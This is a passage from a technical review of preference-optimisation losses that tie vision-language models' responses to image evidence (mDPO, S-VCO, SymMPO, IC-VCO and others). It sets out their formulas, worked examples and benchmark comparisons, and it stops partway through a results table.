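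Average perplexity was lowest with no image and highest with the matching image, even though the matching image should make a caption easiest to predict. This is good evidence that the model does not connect these captions with their images as it should. It is not quite evidence that the model ignores images, because a model that ignored them completely would have the same perplexity in all three cases.

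Other explanations could account for part of the pattern. A model like LLaVA learns to respond to images in long, conversational sentences, so any image might make a short caption less likely. That would explain the low perplexity without an image, but not why the matching image did worse than the contradictory one. Many of the contrasting pictures are synthetic, which might have affected that comparison. The average also includes every word in the caption, and most of them fit both images equally well. Measuring only the words that distinguish the two captions, such as "dog" and "cat", would show more directly whether the model uses the image.

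## Adding a term that contrasts two images

A DPO pair contains two responses to the same image, so the policy can lower the loss by learning which kinds of text to prefer. A common remedy for vision-language models is to add a second comparison that pairs one response with two different images, so that only the image distinguishes the preferred item.

### The mDPO loss

Wang and colleagues proposed such a comparison in mDPO, after finding that DPO worked about as well with the images removed. An ordinary example consists of an image m_w, a prompt x and two responses, y_w and y_l. mDPO adds a damaged copy of the image, m_l, which fits the preferred response less well. It treats (m_w, x, y_w) as preferred to (m_l, x, y_w) and puts the two log-ratios into the DPO formula:

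$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_l,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m_l,x)}\Big)$$

The full loss is an unweighted sum of this image-contrast term, the ordinary DPO loss and the anchor term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mDPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}}$$

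The image-contrast term is meant to make the likelihood of y_w depend on the visual evidence for it. Without the anchor, whose target δ is 0, this term could decrease even if y_w became less likely given either image, as long as its likelihood dropped more with the damaged one.

Training needs no new labels, because a program damages the images. Each pair requires one extra pass through each model to score y_w with m_l.

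The earlier example of the car shows what the new term adds. The training image shows a red car, "red" is preferred to "blue", and β = 0.1. Suppose that m_l is a picture of a blue car:

| Policy | Probability of "red" for the red car | Probability of "red" for the blue car | DPO loss | Image-contrast loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Favours "red" whatever the image | 0.995 | 0.74 | 0.513 | 0.825 |
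| Uses the image | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.513 | 0.575 |

The last two policies have the same DPO loss, but the image-contrast loss is clearly lower for the one that uses the image. The added term doesn't rule out the policy that always favours "red", though, because that policy's two losses add up to 1.338, still slightly less than the reference model's 1.386.

### What mDPO improved

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny-3B on 10,000 pairs from the *Silkie* dataset, with and without each of the added terms:

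| Training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| DPO + anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| DPO + image contrast | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| mDPO (all three) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |

The image-contrast term alone raises the MMHal-Bench score by 0.22, and the anchor alone raises it by 0.08. Together they raise it by 0.68, more than twice the sum of their separate gains. The anchor may stop the policy from satisfying the image-contrast term by making y_w less likely with both images, which would explain the larger combined gain. But the benchmark has only 96 questions and the paper gives no margins of error, so the size of the combined effect is uncertain.

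About half of the gain over DPO comes from the 12 questions that contain a false premise about the image, where the average score rose from 1.50 to 4.17 out of 6. A model that relies on the text tends to accept such a premise, so contrasting two images should help with these questions. Scores for questions about attributes and about the environment fell slightly.

The improvement was smaller for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its MMHal-Bench score was 2.19 before training, 2.14 after DPO and 2.39 after mDPO. On Object HalBench, the share of responses with a hallucination fell from 54.7% to 49.0% with DPO and to 35.7% with mDPO.

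Some of the reduction in hallucination comes with less complete descriptions. On AMBER, Bunny's descriptions covered 75.6% of the labelled objects before training, 74.1% after DPO and 67.4% after mDPO. Wang and colleagues call this loss of coverage minor compared with the fall in hallucinated responses, from 64.9% to 37.7%. The share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated also halved, from 9.8% to 4.9%, so the model did more than mention fewer objects at the same error rate. However, a model that learned to omit low-confidence objects would produce the same pattern without recognising objects any better. With LLaVA-1.5, coverage after mDPO was slightly higher than before training (52.4% against 51.8%), but lower than after DPO (55.1%).

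A later comparison on different data gave mixed results. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO and with mDPO on the same 21,400 examples. mDPO scored higher than DPO on MMHal-Bench (2.71 against 2.44) and on AMBER's yes/no questions (80.6% accuracy against 71.3%). But it hallucinated in 19.9% of Object HalBench descriptions, compared with 12.9% for DPO. The order was the same for the 13-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues suggest that their preference data had errors about fine visual details, which matter more in long descriptions. But DPO used the same response pairs, so those errors alone don't explain why DPO hallucinated less.

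### How later methods make the worse image

Later methods kept the image-contrast formula and mostly changed how they damage the image. *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MFPO, which damages only the parts of the image that the response is about. *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) damages the whole image and adds finer comparisons of the text. EMPO, the entity-centred method of Wu and colleagues, edits objects out of the image. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proposed oriented pickup preference optimisation (OPPO), which also creates a better image than the original.

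| Method | Worse image | Level of the image-contrast term | Other terms besides DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| mDPO | random crop | whole response | anchor |
| MFPO | noise on key regions | whole response | anchor |
| CHiP | noise everywhere | whole response | changed segments, single tokens |
| EMPO | objects deleted or replaced | whole response, with extra weight on object words | contrast between two prompts |
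| OPPO | noise everywhere | whole response | better image, key spans, single tokens |

V-DPO, another method from 2024, uses a generative model to repaint key elements of the image, according to Liu and colleagues. MFPO, CHiP and OPPO instead add noise to the image, using part of the procedure for training diffusion models. These models learn to create images by removing random noise that was added to training images in many small steps. The three methods only add the noise, typically for 500 steps, which leaves the image degraded but not blank.

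MFPO makes its worse image in three steps:

1. **Find the key words.** It links the words of the text in a graph by position and meaning, then ranks them with an algorithm similar to the one Google developed for web pages.
2. **Find the regions.** A segmentation model, which outlines objects in an image, locates whatever each key word refers to.
3. **Add noise.** Only these regions receive noise, unless the model finds none, in which case the whole image does.

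In manual checks of 100 examples each, 86% of the key words named important objects, and the segmentation model found the right region more than 90% of the time.

EMPO also starts from the objects in the text. GPT-4o mini lists them, a detector locates them, and an image generator removes 30% of them or replaces them with others. The replacements are incorrect objects that appear frequently, which targets the tendency to report a car whenever there is a road. CLIP then checks whether the edit worked. Such an edit makes part of the response false, whereas the whole response may still be true of a noisy or cropped image.

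### Which damage works best

The choice of m_l makes a large difference. The table combines tests by Wang and colleagues on Bunny-3B and by Fu and colleagues on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6. The percentages are the share of Object HalBench responses that contain a hallucination, and the scores are from MMHal-Bench.

| Worse image | mDPO: hallucination | mDPO: score | CHiP: hallucination | CHiP: score |
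|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image-contrast term | 40.3% | 2.36 | 9.2% | 2.7 |
| Another image at random | 40.7% | 2.81 | 10.9% | 2.9 |
| All black | – | – | 9.4% | 2.4 |
| Rotated | – | – | 7.8% | 2.8 |
| Standard augmentation | 32.3% | 2.82 | – | – |
| Random crop | – | – | 5.8% | 2.8 |
| Crop, 20–50% | 33.7% | 2.92 | – | – |
| Crop, 0–20% | 27.0% | 2.96 | – | – |
| Noise, 500 steps | – | – | 4.9% | 2.9 |

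Random images did not improve the Object HalBench score in either test, although they did raise the MMHal-Bench score. Both papers explain this by how hard the two images are to tell apart. A random image is easy to distinguish from the original, so the policy can satisfy the term with only a rough idea of what the image shows. If a damaged copy is too close to the original, the response may fit both images equally well, and the label is then almost arbitrary.

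It isn't clear how much of the image mDPO's best crop keeps. The paper describes the method as "randomly cropping less than 20% of the original image", which could mean keeping less than a fifth or cutting off less than a fifth. It also says that the result contains insufficient visual information, which fits the first reading better. If the crop keeps less than a fifth, the more heavily damaged of the two crops worked best. If it cuts off less than a fifth, many of the rejected images would still support the whole response, and training would lower the probability of correct descriptions.

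A policy can also satisfy the image-contrast term by learning to recognise damage. If it only makes y_w less likely when an image is noisy or badly cropped, the loss falls but the policy's responses to clean images stay the same. Jiang and colleagues suspect something like this happens with simple damage, which they say the model may learn to spot within a few training steps.

In their tests, adding noise only to the key regions worked best. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, this gave a hallucination rate of 13.4% on Object HalBench, compared with 16.5% for noise on a random 20% of the image and 21.7% for noise everywhere. Without any image-contrast term the rate was 21.9%, so noise over the whole image made almost no difference. This is hard to reconcile with CHiP, where the same kind of noise worked best, though the two methods use different models and text losses.

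Jiang and colleagues also compared MFPO with mDPO on the same 7-billion-parameter model and preference dataset, and found hallucination rates of 13.4% for MFPO and 29.3% for mDPO. The image-contrast term can't account for the whole gap, because MFPO still did better than mDPO without it. MFPO trains on the pairs in order of difficulty, starting with those where the model's predictions are most certain. Training on all the pairs at once raised its hallucination rate to 16.0%.

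### Adding finer comparisons of the text

An image-contrast term computed over a whole response doesn't identify which words depend on the image. CHiP uses two further text losses for this. The first compares the responses again with extra weight on the segments that differ, much as Yu and colleagues did with human corrections. The second, which has a weight of only 0.1, compares the policy with the reference model token by token. As printed, the only trainable part of this second loss falls as the policy moves away from the reference model on the rejected response, so nothing in the loss limits that movement.

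Fu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6 on about 5,000 pairs of original and corrected responses. With DPO alone, 11.0% of Object HalBench responses contained a hallucination. Adding the image-contrast term reduced this to 9.8%, and adding the two text losses instead reduced it to 9.2%. Using all of these losses together reduced it to 4.9%. As with mDPO, the combination did much better than its parts. The difference between 11.0% and 9.8% is only about four of the 300 descriptions, which is weak evidence that the image-contrast term helps much on its own.

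Coverage fell again with CHiP, whose descriptions on AMBER included 57.8% of the labelled objects, against 61.0% both before training and after DPO. The share of descriptions with a hallucination fell from 48.6% before training to 38.9% with DPO and 24.5% with CHiP.

EMPO also contrasts two prompts with the image and response held fixed. GPT-4o mini rewrites the prompt to mention a different object, attribute or relationship, and the policy is trained to give y_w a lower probability after the rewritten prompt than after the original. Wu and colleagues found that rewritten prompts hurt performance when they differed in style from the originals, presumably because the style then revealed which prompts had been rewritten. They therefore kept only rewrites with the same sentence structure as the original.

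### Ranking three versions of an image

OPPO ranks three versions of each image: a clearer one m₊, the original m, and a noisy one m₋. Write ℓ(m) for the log-ratio of y_w given the image m. The image-contrast part of the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta_1[\ell(m_+)-\ell(m)]\big)-\log\sigma\big(\beta_2[\ell(m)-\ell(m_-)]\big)$$

OPPO makes the clearer version by stretching the regions that the model attends to when it reads the question, so that they fill more of the image. Zou and colleagues got the idea from models that attended to the right place but still gave wrong answers. For example, one model misread the bus number 727 as 720 although it was attending to the digits. Stretching the image raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in photographs, from 49.3% to 58.1% without further training.

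They conclude that models often detect the evidence but give it too little weight. The experiment is equally consistent with a failure of perception. LLaVA-1.5's encoder works at a fixed resolution, so it captures more detail when small text is enlarged, which may be why accuracy improved.

The original image is the dispreferred one in the first comparison and the preferred one in the second, so with β₁ = β₂ the two gradients on ℓ(m) cancel at the start of training. The image-contrast part initially raises the likelihood of y_w only for the stretched image and lowers it only for the noisy one, although users will supply neither. The benefit for ordinary images has to come from shared weights and the other terms.

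In tests on LLaVA-NeXT, OPPO reduced Object HalBench hallucinations from 11.3% to 4.3%, compared with 8.7% for mDPO and 5.4% for CHiP. The rate was 9.0% without the image-contrast part, and 7.5% when Zou and colleagues shifted the attention maps at random so that the stretching enlarged irrelevant regions. Most of that part's benefit therefore seems to depend on enlarging the right region of the image. The ablations are somewhat erratic, though, since removing both of the finer text losses raised the rate less (to 5.7%) than removing either one alone (to 6.6% and 7.0%).

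With the newer Qwen2.5-VL, all the methods had much smaller effects. The hallucination rate was 40.7% before training, 38.5% with DPO, 39.2% with mDPO and 35.8% with OPPO. The published comparison on LLaVA-1.5 is less useful because most of its figures for mDPO are identical to those in the original mDPO paper, even though Zou and colleagues say they re-evaluated every baseline.

The image-contrast methods made the model worse at reading documents. On KIE-HVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in documents, accuracy fell from 43.5% before preference training to 29.0% after DPO, 27.8% after mDPO and 31.6% after OPPO. Zou and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the benchmark's long instructions, which a small model may follow less well after training against hallucination.

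### The partition function no longer cancels

The main theoretical objection to the image-contrast term is that it doesn't follow from the RLHF objective, because the two items have different images and their partition functions don't cancel. As Liu and colleagues show, the difference in reward is

$$r(m_w,x,y_w)-r(m_l,x,y_w)=u+c$$

where u is the margin that mDPO uses and c is the leftover term:

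$$c=\beta\log Z(m_w,x)-\beta\log Z(m_l,x)$$

A loss derived from Bradley-Terry would be −log σ(u + c), but mDPO and its successors use −log σ(u). For a given reward and reference model, c is constant for each pair, so leaving it out changes the weight of the pair's gradient but not its direction. The weight should be σ(−u − c) instead of σ(−u). At the start of training, when u = 0, a pair with c = 2 should get a weight of 0.12 and one with c = −2 a weight of 0.88, but both get 0.5.

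The omission can make the loss push the policy away from the RLHF optimum. Suppose that β = 1, that "red" and "blue" are the only possible answers, and that "blue" always has a reward of 0:

| | Clear image of a red car | Noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's probability of "red" | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| True reward of "red" | 2 | 1 |
| Best policy's probability of "red" | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Implicit reward of "red" | 0.19 | 0.38 |
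| β log Z | 1.81 | 0.62 |

The true reward of "red" is higher for the clear image, but its implicit reward is higher for the noisy one. This is because the reference model already did well on the clear image, which left less room for improvement. For the best policy, u is therefore −0.19 and the image-contrast loss is 0.79, which is worse than the 0.69 of an untrained policy. Adding the offset of 1.19 raises the margin to 1, the true difference in reward, and lowers the loss to 0.31.

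Liu and colleagues argue that treating the offset c as zero for every pair makes the policy attend too much to uninformative images and too little to complex ones. They don't test this by restoring c, which would require the true reward and a sum over all possible responses. Making c a free parameter wouldn't work either. The original image is preferred in every comparison, so training could lower the loss by raising c without changing the policy.

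The offset should be small when the two images allow responses of similar quality, which is another reason to prefer mild damage. EMPO's contrast between two prompts has the same problem, with Z(m, x) and Z(m, x′) in place of the two terms above.

### A training signal in its own right

One can defend the image-contrast term without deriving it from RLHF. Its margin can be rearranged as

$$u=\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_l,x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid m_l,x)}\Big]$$

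The first logarithm measures how much more likely the response y_w is under the policy with the original image than with the damaged one, and the second measures the same for the reference model. Lowering the loss therefore makes the policy's likelihood for y_w depend more on the image than the reference model's does. This is a reasonable goal whether or not any partition function cancels.

This is close to increasing the mutual information between image and response, which measures how much one reveals about the other. If m_l contained no useful information, π_θ(y_w | m_l, x) would be roughly the probability of the response given the prompt alone. The first logarithm would then be the pointwise mutual information,

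$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}$$

and its average over images and the policy's own responses would be the mutual information. A policy that ignored images would score zero.

If m_l is an image drawn at random from those that accompany the prompt, the image-contrast term is an InfoNCE loss with two candidates, in which the policy has to pick the image that a response belongs to. The mutual information between the images and the preferred responses in the data is then at least log 2 minus the average loss. The bound holds only for randomly drawn images, which did not improve Object HalBench results in the tests of mDPO and CHiP. Crops and local noise work better, but the bound does not cover them.

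Zou and colleagues also analyse the term as a ranking loss that needs no partition function. If the log-ratio of y_w differs by ε between two images that are a distance d apart, then it must change at a rate of at least ε/d somewhere on the line between them. A successful image-contrast term therefore guarantees that the policy is somewhat sensitive to the image, but not that it is sensitive to the relevant details, since a policy that only detects noise would also produce such a difference.

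Another option is to remove the image to create a worse response instead of a worse input. In *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (2025), the reference model answers the prompt without the image, and a second DPO term favours y_w over this blind answer. The loss scores both responses with the image present, so the partition functions cancel. However, the two responses now differ in wording, so the policy may again learn to tell them apart without using the image.

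## Symmetric terms over two images and two responses

A policy can lower an image-contrast loss just by learning to recognise damaged images. For example, if it lowers the log-ratio of every response by 10 whenever an image looks noisy, the loss at β = 0.1 falls from 0.693 to 0.313.

A symmetric term removes this shortcut by giving the second image its own correct response. Each example has two images, m₁ and m₂, one prompt x, and two responses. Response y₁ fits m₁ and contradicts m₂, while y₂ fits m₂ and contradicts m₁. Because each image fits one of the responses, a policy gains nothing by rejecting either image outright.

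### Attending to one image and rejecting the other

Wu and colleagues, who compared the perplexity of captions with and without their images, built such a loss and called it symmetrical visual contrastive optimisation (S-VCO). It measures each image against having no image at all. Write ℓ(m, y) for the log-ratio of y given the image m, and ℓ(∅, y) for its log-ratio when the prompt comes without an image. S-VCO then has an "attend" loss for the matching image and a "reject" loss for the contradictory one:

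$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attend}}(m_1,y_1)=-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\ell(m_1,y_1)-\ell(\varnothing,y_1)]\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reject}}(m_2,y_1)=-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\ell(\varnothing,y_1)-\ell(m_2,y_1)]\big)$$

The two margins add up to the margin of an ordinary image-contrast term. At the start of training, the attend loss pushes ℓ(∅, y₁) down as strongly as the reject loss pushes it up, so the gradient is the same as the image-contrast term's. Later, the split between the margins also matters. The two losses total 0.627 if the margins are 1 and 1, but 0.820 if they are 0 and 2, so the S-VCO loss is lower for a policy that both attends and rejects. However, the policy can also lower the loss by changing how likely y₁ is without an image, which evens out the margins but doesn't affect its responses to pictures.

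The full loss adds the same two terms with the roles reversed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{S-VCO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attend}}(m_1,y_1)+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reject}}(m_2,y_1)+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{attend}}(m_2,y_2)+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reject}}(m_1,y_2)$$

The reversed terms matter even when m₂ is a realistic picture, because image generators made most of the contrasting pictures and a policy could learn to recognise their style. Without the reversed terms, the policy that lowers every log-ratio by 10 on images like m₂ has a loss of 1.006, well below the untrained policy's 1.386. With them, its loss is 3.013, above the untrained policy's 2.773.

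Like mDPO, S-VCO does not follow from the RLHF objective. Its terms compare three different inputs (m₁, m₂ and no image), so the partition functions don't cancel. Reversing the roles produces leftover terms of opposite sign, but these don't cancel either because each is inside its own logarithm.

### A dataset of minimal differences

S-VCO needs pairs of images that differ in a detail the text mentions. Wu and colleagues started with about 128,000 pairs from two existing collections, CounterCurate and FineCops-Ref, in which someone had replaced an object, changed an attribute or a count, or swapped positions. Some of the edits had failed, leaving a picture that didn't contradict the original. They therefore kept a pair only if it passed two tests:

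- **The pictures look different.** Their similarity is below 0.5 according to DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text.
- **The pictures mean nearly the same.** Their similarity is above 0.7 according to SigLIP, an encoder trained on images and text much as CLIP was.

Left–right swaps did not go through the filter. GPT-4o then wrote a question for each pair and rephrased the two captions as answers, for example that the woman sweeping the floor has blonde hair and that she has black hair. The dataset, MVC, has 11,149 pairs, of which 7,189 concern objects or attributes, 3,041 concern positions and 919 concern counts.

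The table gives the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate and the average relative improvement across nine measures from eight benchmarks. The two starting models are LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B, a later model that accepts several images at once.

| Training on MVC | LLaVA-1.5: hallucination | LLaVA-1.5: average gain | Interleave: hallucination | Interleave: average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
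| None | 57% | – | 46% | – |
| DPO | 53% | 7.5% | 38% | 4.7% |
| mDPO | 56% | 1.4% | 38% | 4.7% |
| S-VCO | 46% | 12.2% | 35% | 8.6% |
| S-VCO without the reversed terms | – | – | 39% | 6.0% |
| S-VCO on unfiltered pairs | – | – | 35% | 6.8% |
| Fine-tuning on both responses | – | – | 46% | −2.0% |

Much of the improvement comes from the data. Plain DPO on MVC achieved more than half of S-VCO's average gain on both models, whereas DPO on the *Silkie* data had almost no effect (0.8% and −0.1%). The gain depends on the contrast between responses, because fine-tuning on the same images and text made the model slightly worse. Reversing the roles added 2.6 points to the average gain, more than the filtering and rewriting did.

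These averages probably overstate S-VCO's gains somewhat. MMHal-Bench counts twice and accounts for more than half of the gain on the Interleave model, although it has only 96 questions. Wu and colleagues also saved about 22 checkpoints per run on MVC and reported the one with the best average on these same benchmarks. They did this for every method, so it affects the size of the gains more than the ranking. mDPO's weak result on LLaVA-1.5 may be due to its learning rate, which they cut to a tenth of the other methods' to keep training stable.

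The gains were largest on benchmarks where the starting model did much worse without the images. On ScienceQA, where images help little, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 73.9%. This supports the claim that S-VCO improves the use of images rather than general answering ability.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*. They added S-VCO's four terms, with a weight of 0.2, to a response-contrast term and an image-contrast term, and trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on about 21,000 pairs, including pairs from MVC, in order of difficulty. Adding the symmetric terms cut the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate from 45.8% to 32.3%, and the symmetric terms alone gave 34.4%. On Object HalBench, the rate fell only from 7.3% to 7.0%, a difference of one description in 300.

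Making the two images more alike doesn't always help. In *Learning More from Less*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 pairs of charts by changing only the part of the plotting code that determines the answer, such as the height of a bar. They discarded the 60% of pairs that looked most alike because they reasoned that overly difficult examples add noise. Training InternVL3.5-8B on the other 4,000 with a response-contrast and an image-contrast term raised its accuracy on CharXiv, a benchmark of charts from scientific papers, from 68.0% to 72.8%, compared with 69.7% after fine-tuning on 300,000 ordinary examples. The image encoder stayed frozen, so if it encodes two charts almost identically, training can do little to help the language model tell them apart.

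### Comparing responses under each image

Liu and colleagues, who raised the partition-function objection to mDPO, also use two images and two responses, but compare the responses instead of the images. Their method is symmetric multimodal preference optimisation (SymMPO), and its central term is the pair loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pair}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\ell(m_1,y_1)-\ell(m_1,y_2)]\big)-\log\sigma\big(\beta[\ell(m_2,y_2)-\ell(m_2,y_1)]\big)$$

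Each comparison has a single image and prompt, so Z(m₁, x) cancels from one and Z(m₂, x) from the other. The pair loss is therefore the DPO loss on two ordinary examples, where the second uses the other image and reverses the preference label. With suitable data, existing DPO code can compute it unchanged.

The same four log-ratios could instead be grouped by response, comparing m₁ with m₂ for y₁ and m₂ with m₁ for y₂, which gives an image-contrast term in both directions. At the start of training, both groupings push ℓ(m₁, y₁) and ℓ(m₂, y₂) up and the other two down with equal weight, so their gradients are the same until the policy has changed enough for the margins to differ.

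To see how they diverge, suppose that training raises the log-ratio of y₁ by 3 and lowers that of y₂ by 1, whatever the image. With β = 0.1, the response-contrast loss for m₁ falls to 0.513 and the image-contrast loss for y₁ stays at 0.693. The pair loss rises to 0.513 + 0.913 = 1.426, because the policy now ranks the responses to m₂ in the wrong order. The table compares this policy with three others:

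| Change to the policy | Response contrast | Image contrast | Pair loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| y₁ up by 3 and y₂ down by 1 for both images | 0.513 | 0.693 | 1.426 |
| Both responses down by 10 for m₂ only | 0.693 | 0.313 | 1.386 |
| Matching response up by 3 and other down by 1 | 0.513 | 0.513 | 1.026 |

Only the last policy has learned which response belongs to which image, and only that policy lowers the pair loss.

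This holds for every change that ignores the image. As in the earlier analysis of DPO, such a change gives each response a log-ratio of g(x, y) − log C(m, x), where the rescaling term C is the same for both responses to an image. Let d = β[g(x, y₁) − g(x, y₂)]. The margin is d for m₁ and −d for m₂, so the pair loss is

$$-\log\sigma(d)-\log\sigma(-d)=\log\big[(1+e^{-d})(1+e^{d})\big]=\log\big(2+e^{d}+e^{-d}\big)$$

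Since e^d + e^(−d) − 2 is the square of e^(d/2) − e^(−d/2), it is never negative. The expression in the last logarithm is therefore at least 4, so the loss of a policy that does not use the image is at least 2 log 2 = 1.386. It equals this minimum only when d = 0, meaning that training has not changed the odds of y₁ against y₂.

A one-sided image-contrast term has no such guarantee. In the earlier car example, the reference model answers "red" with probability 0.80 for the red car and 0.05 for the blue one. Lowering g for "red" by 4 reduces these to 0.07 and 0.001. The rescaling makes the log-ratio fall further for the blue car, so the image-contrast loss drops to 0.62, even though the policy now gives the wrong answer for the red car. Adding the reversed comparison, for "blue", brings the total to 1.392. The bound of 1.386 applies here too, because the rescaling enters the two margins with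 opposite signs. By the same argument, no image-blind change can bring S-VCO's four terms below 4 log 2.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, prefer comparisons across images for a different reason. They train a model to answer questions about microscope slides of tissue, where some findings are much more common than others. Their loss, Pair-DPO, compares one answer across two slides with opposite findings, so the part of the reward that depends only on the text cancels within each comparison. In SymMPO, it cancels only when the two halves are added, as 0.513 and 0.913 illustrate. Pair-DPO therefore neither rewards nor penalises the model for knowing that a finding is common. The car example shows that this is only approximately true for short answers, because rescaling the probabilities affects each image differently. The partition functions don't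 cancel in Pair-DPO either.

Their choice of images addresses a shortcut that the bound does not cover. If the second image in every pair is synthetic and the second response describes a slightly odd scene, a policy can lower a symmetric loss by linking a synthetic look with odd descriptions, which uses the image but not the relevant detail. Zhang and colleagues pair real slides from different patients with the same type of cancer and the same source hospital, so the staining and the scanner provide few clues. SymMPO also uses real images, pairing each one in its dataset with its nearest neighbour by CLIP similarity.

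### SymMPO's other terms

The pair loss is only part of SymMPO. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SymMPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pair}}+0.0001\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{margin}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}}$$

with β = 0.1. The anchor term, with a target of 0, covers both y₁ with m₁ and y₂ with m₂. The DPO term compares y₁ with a separate rejected response y_l for the same image, and the bound does not apply to it. An image-blind policy can lower the DPO loss by favouring y₁ and y₂ equally over y_l, which leaves the pair loss at 1.386. The pair loss thus gives the policy a reason to use the image but doesn't remove DPO's reason to learn from text alone.

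The margin-consistency term is the squared difference between the gaps for the two images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{margin}}=\Big(\big[\ell(m_1,y_1)-\ell(m_1,y_2)\big]-\big[\ell(m_2,y_2)-\ell(m_2,y_1)\big]\Big)^2$$

Liu and colleagues reason that a policy's preferences should be about equally strong for two nearly identical images. The image-blind policy in the table has gaps of 4 and −4, so this term is 64, or 0.0064 after weighting. With gaps of 50 and −50, the weighted term would be 1, so it matters mainly when the gaps are large.

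The premise is doubtful for the images used. In one example pair, one image shows a rocky outcrop in a green wood and the other shows a fallen log among autumn trees. The two descriptions have little in common, so there is no obvious reason for the policy to be equally confident about both. An open vision-language model captions each image, and a text model then uses the caption to sort the claims in sampled responses into true and false and to write the preferred response, so errors in the caption can end up in responses labelled as correct.

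Their ablations with LLaVA-1.5-7B suggest that all of the terms help with questions, but not necessarily with descriptions:

| Training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination | Object HalBench hallucination | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SymMPO | 2.89 | 42.7% | 19.5% | 82.6% |
| Without the pair loss | 2.53 | 50.0% | 18.1% | 81.7% |
| Without margin consistency | 2.40 | 54.2% | 21.1% | 82.0% |
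| Without the anchor | 2.39 | 59.4% | 21.6% | 79.5% |

Removing the pair loss adds seven hallucinated answers out of 96 on MMHal-Bench, but slightly reduces the share of Object HalBench descriptions with a hallucination. Li and colleagues' symmetric terms also helped much more with questions than with descriptions. A question directs the model to a particular detail, as the pairs in MVC do, whereas a long description can go wrong on details that no pair covers. Removing the margin term does more harm on MMHal-Bench than removing the pair loss, which is surprising given the margin term's tiny weight, but with only 96 questions this order could easily be due to chance.

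Liu and colleagues also tested five kinds of second image: the nearest neighbour, an all-black image, a crop with half the width and height, a noisy copy, and a synthetic picture generated from a caption of the original. SymMPO did better than mDPO with every kind except the black image. Its best results came from nearest neighbours, noisy copies and synthetic pictures. A black image has no content for y₂ to describe, so half of the pair loss trains the model on a meaningless response. mDPO avoids this problem because it needs no response to the second image. Noise works better than one might expect from the shortcut argument, perhaps because the noisy copy has its own preferred response and rejecting the image no longer lowers the loss.

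### Putting both images in one prompt

SymMPO restores the cancellation, but the policy never sees the two images side by side. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, put both in the same prompt. Their method, in-context visual contrastive optimisation (IC-VCO), joins the images into a sequence M and adds an instruction to respond based on the first or the second one. If x₁ is the prompt that asks about m₁, the loss is

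$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{multi}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid M,x_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid M,x_1)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid M,x_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid M,x_1)}\Big)$$

and a second copy asks about m₂ and prefers y₂. Both responses in each comparison have the same input, so Z(M, x₁) cancels. The order of the images is random, which prevents the policy from learning that the original always comes first.

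Users normally show a model one image at a time, so IC-VCO also applies DPO to each image separately. A distillation term links the two kinds of training. If the policy ranks the responses correctly with both images present but its preference is weaker with one, the term pulls the single-image preference towards the two-image one. Each kind of input also has an anchor term.

Deng and colleagues also made harder training pairs by editing the images in the SymMPO data. A vision-language model chooses one detail to change and rewrites only the matching words of the response. An image editor then makes the change, and the vision-language model checks the result. This worked for 91% of the examples and gave 19,453 pairs. The edited images average 94.7 out of 100 in CLIP similarity to the originals, compared with 72.9 for images synthesised from captions. Because the two responses differ in only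 a few words, the single-image DPO loss can score just those words.

They trained two 7-billion-parameter models with each method on both the synthetic and the edited pairs. The scores are averages over five benchmarks of hallucination, robustness and visual perception. Before training, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave scored 59.14 and LLaVA-OneVision 62.46.

| Training | Interleave, synthetic | Interleave, edited | OneVision, synthetic | OneVision, edited |
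|---|---|---|---|---|
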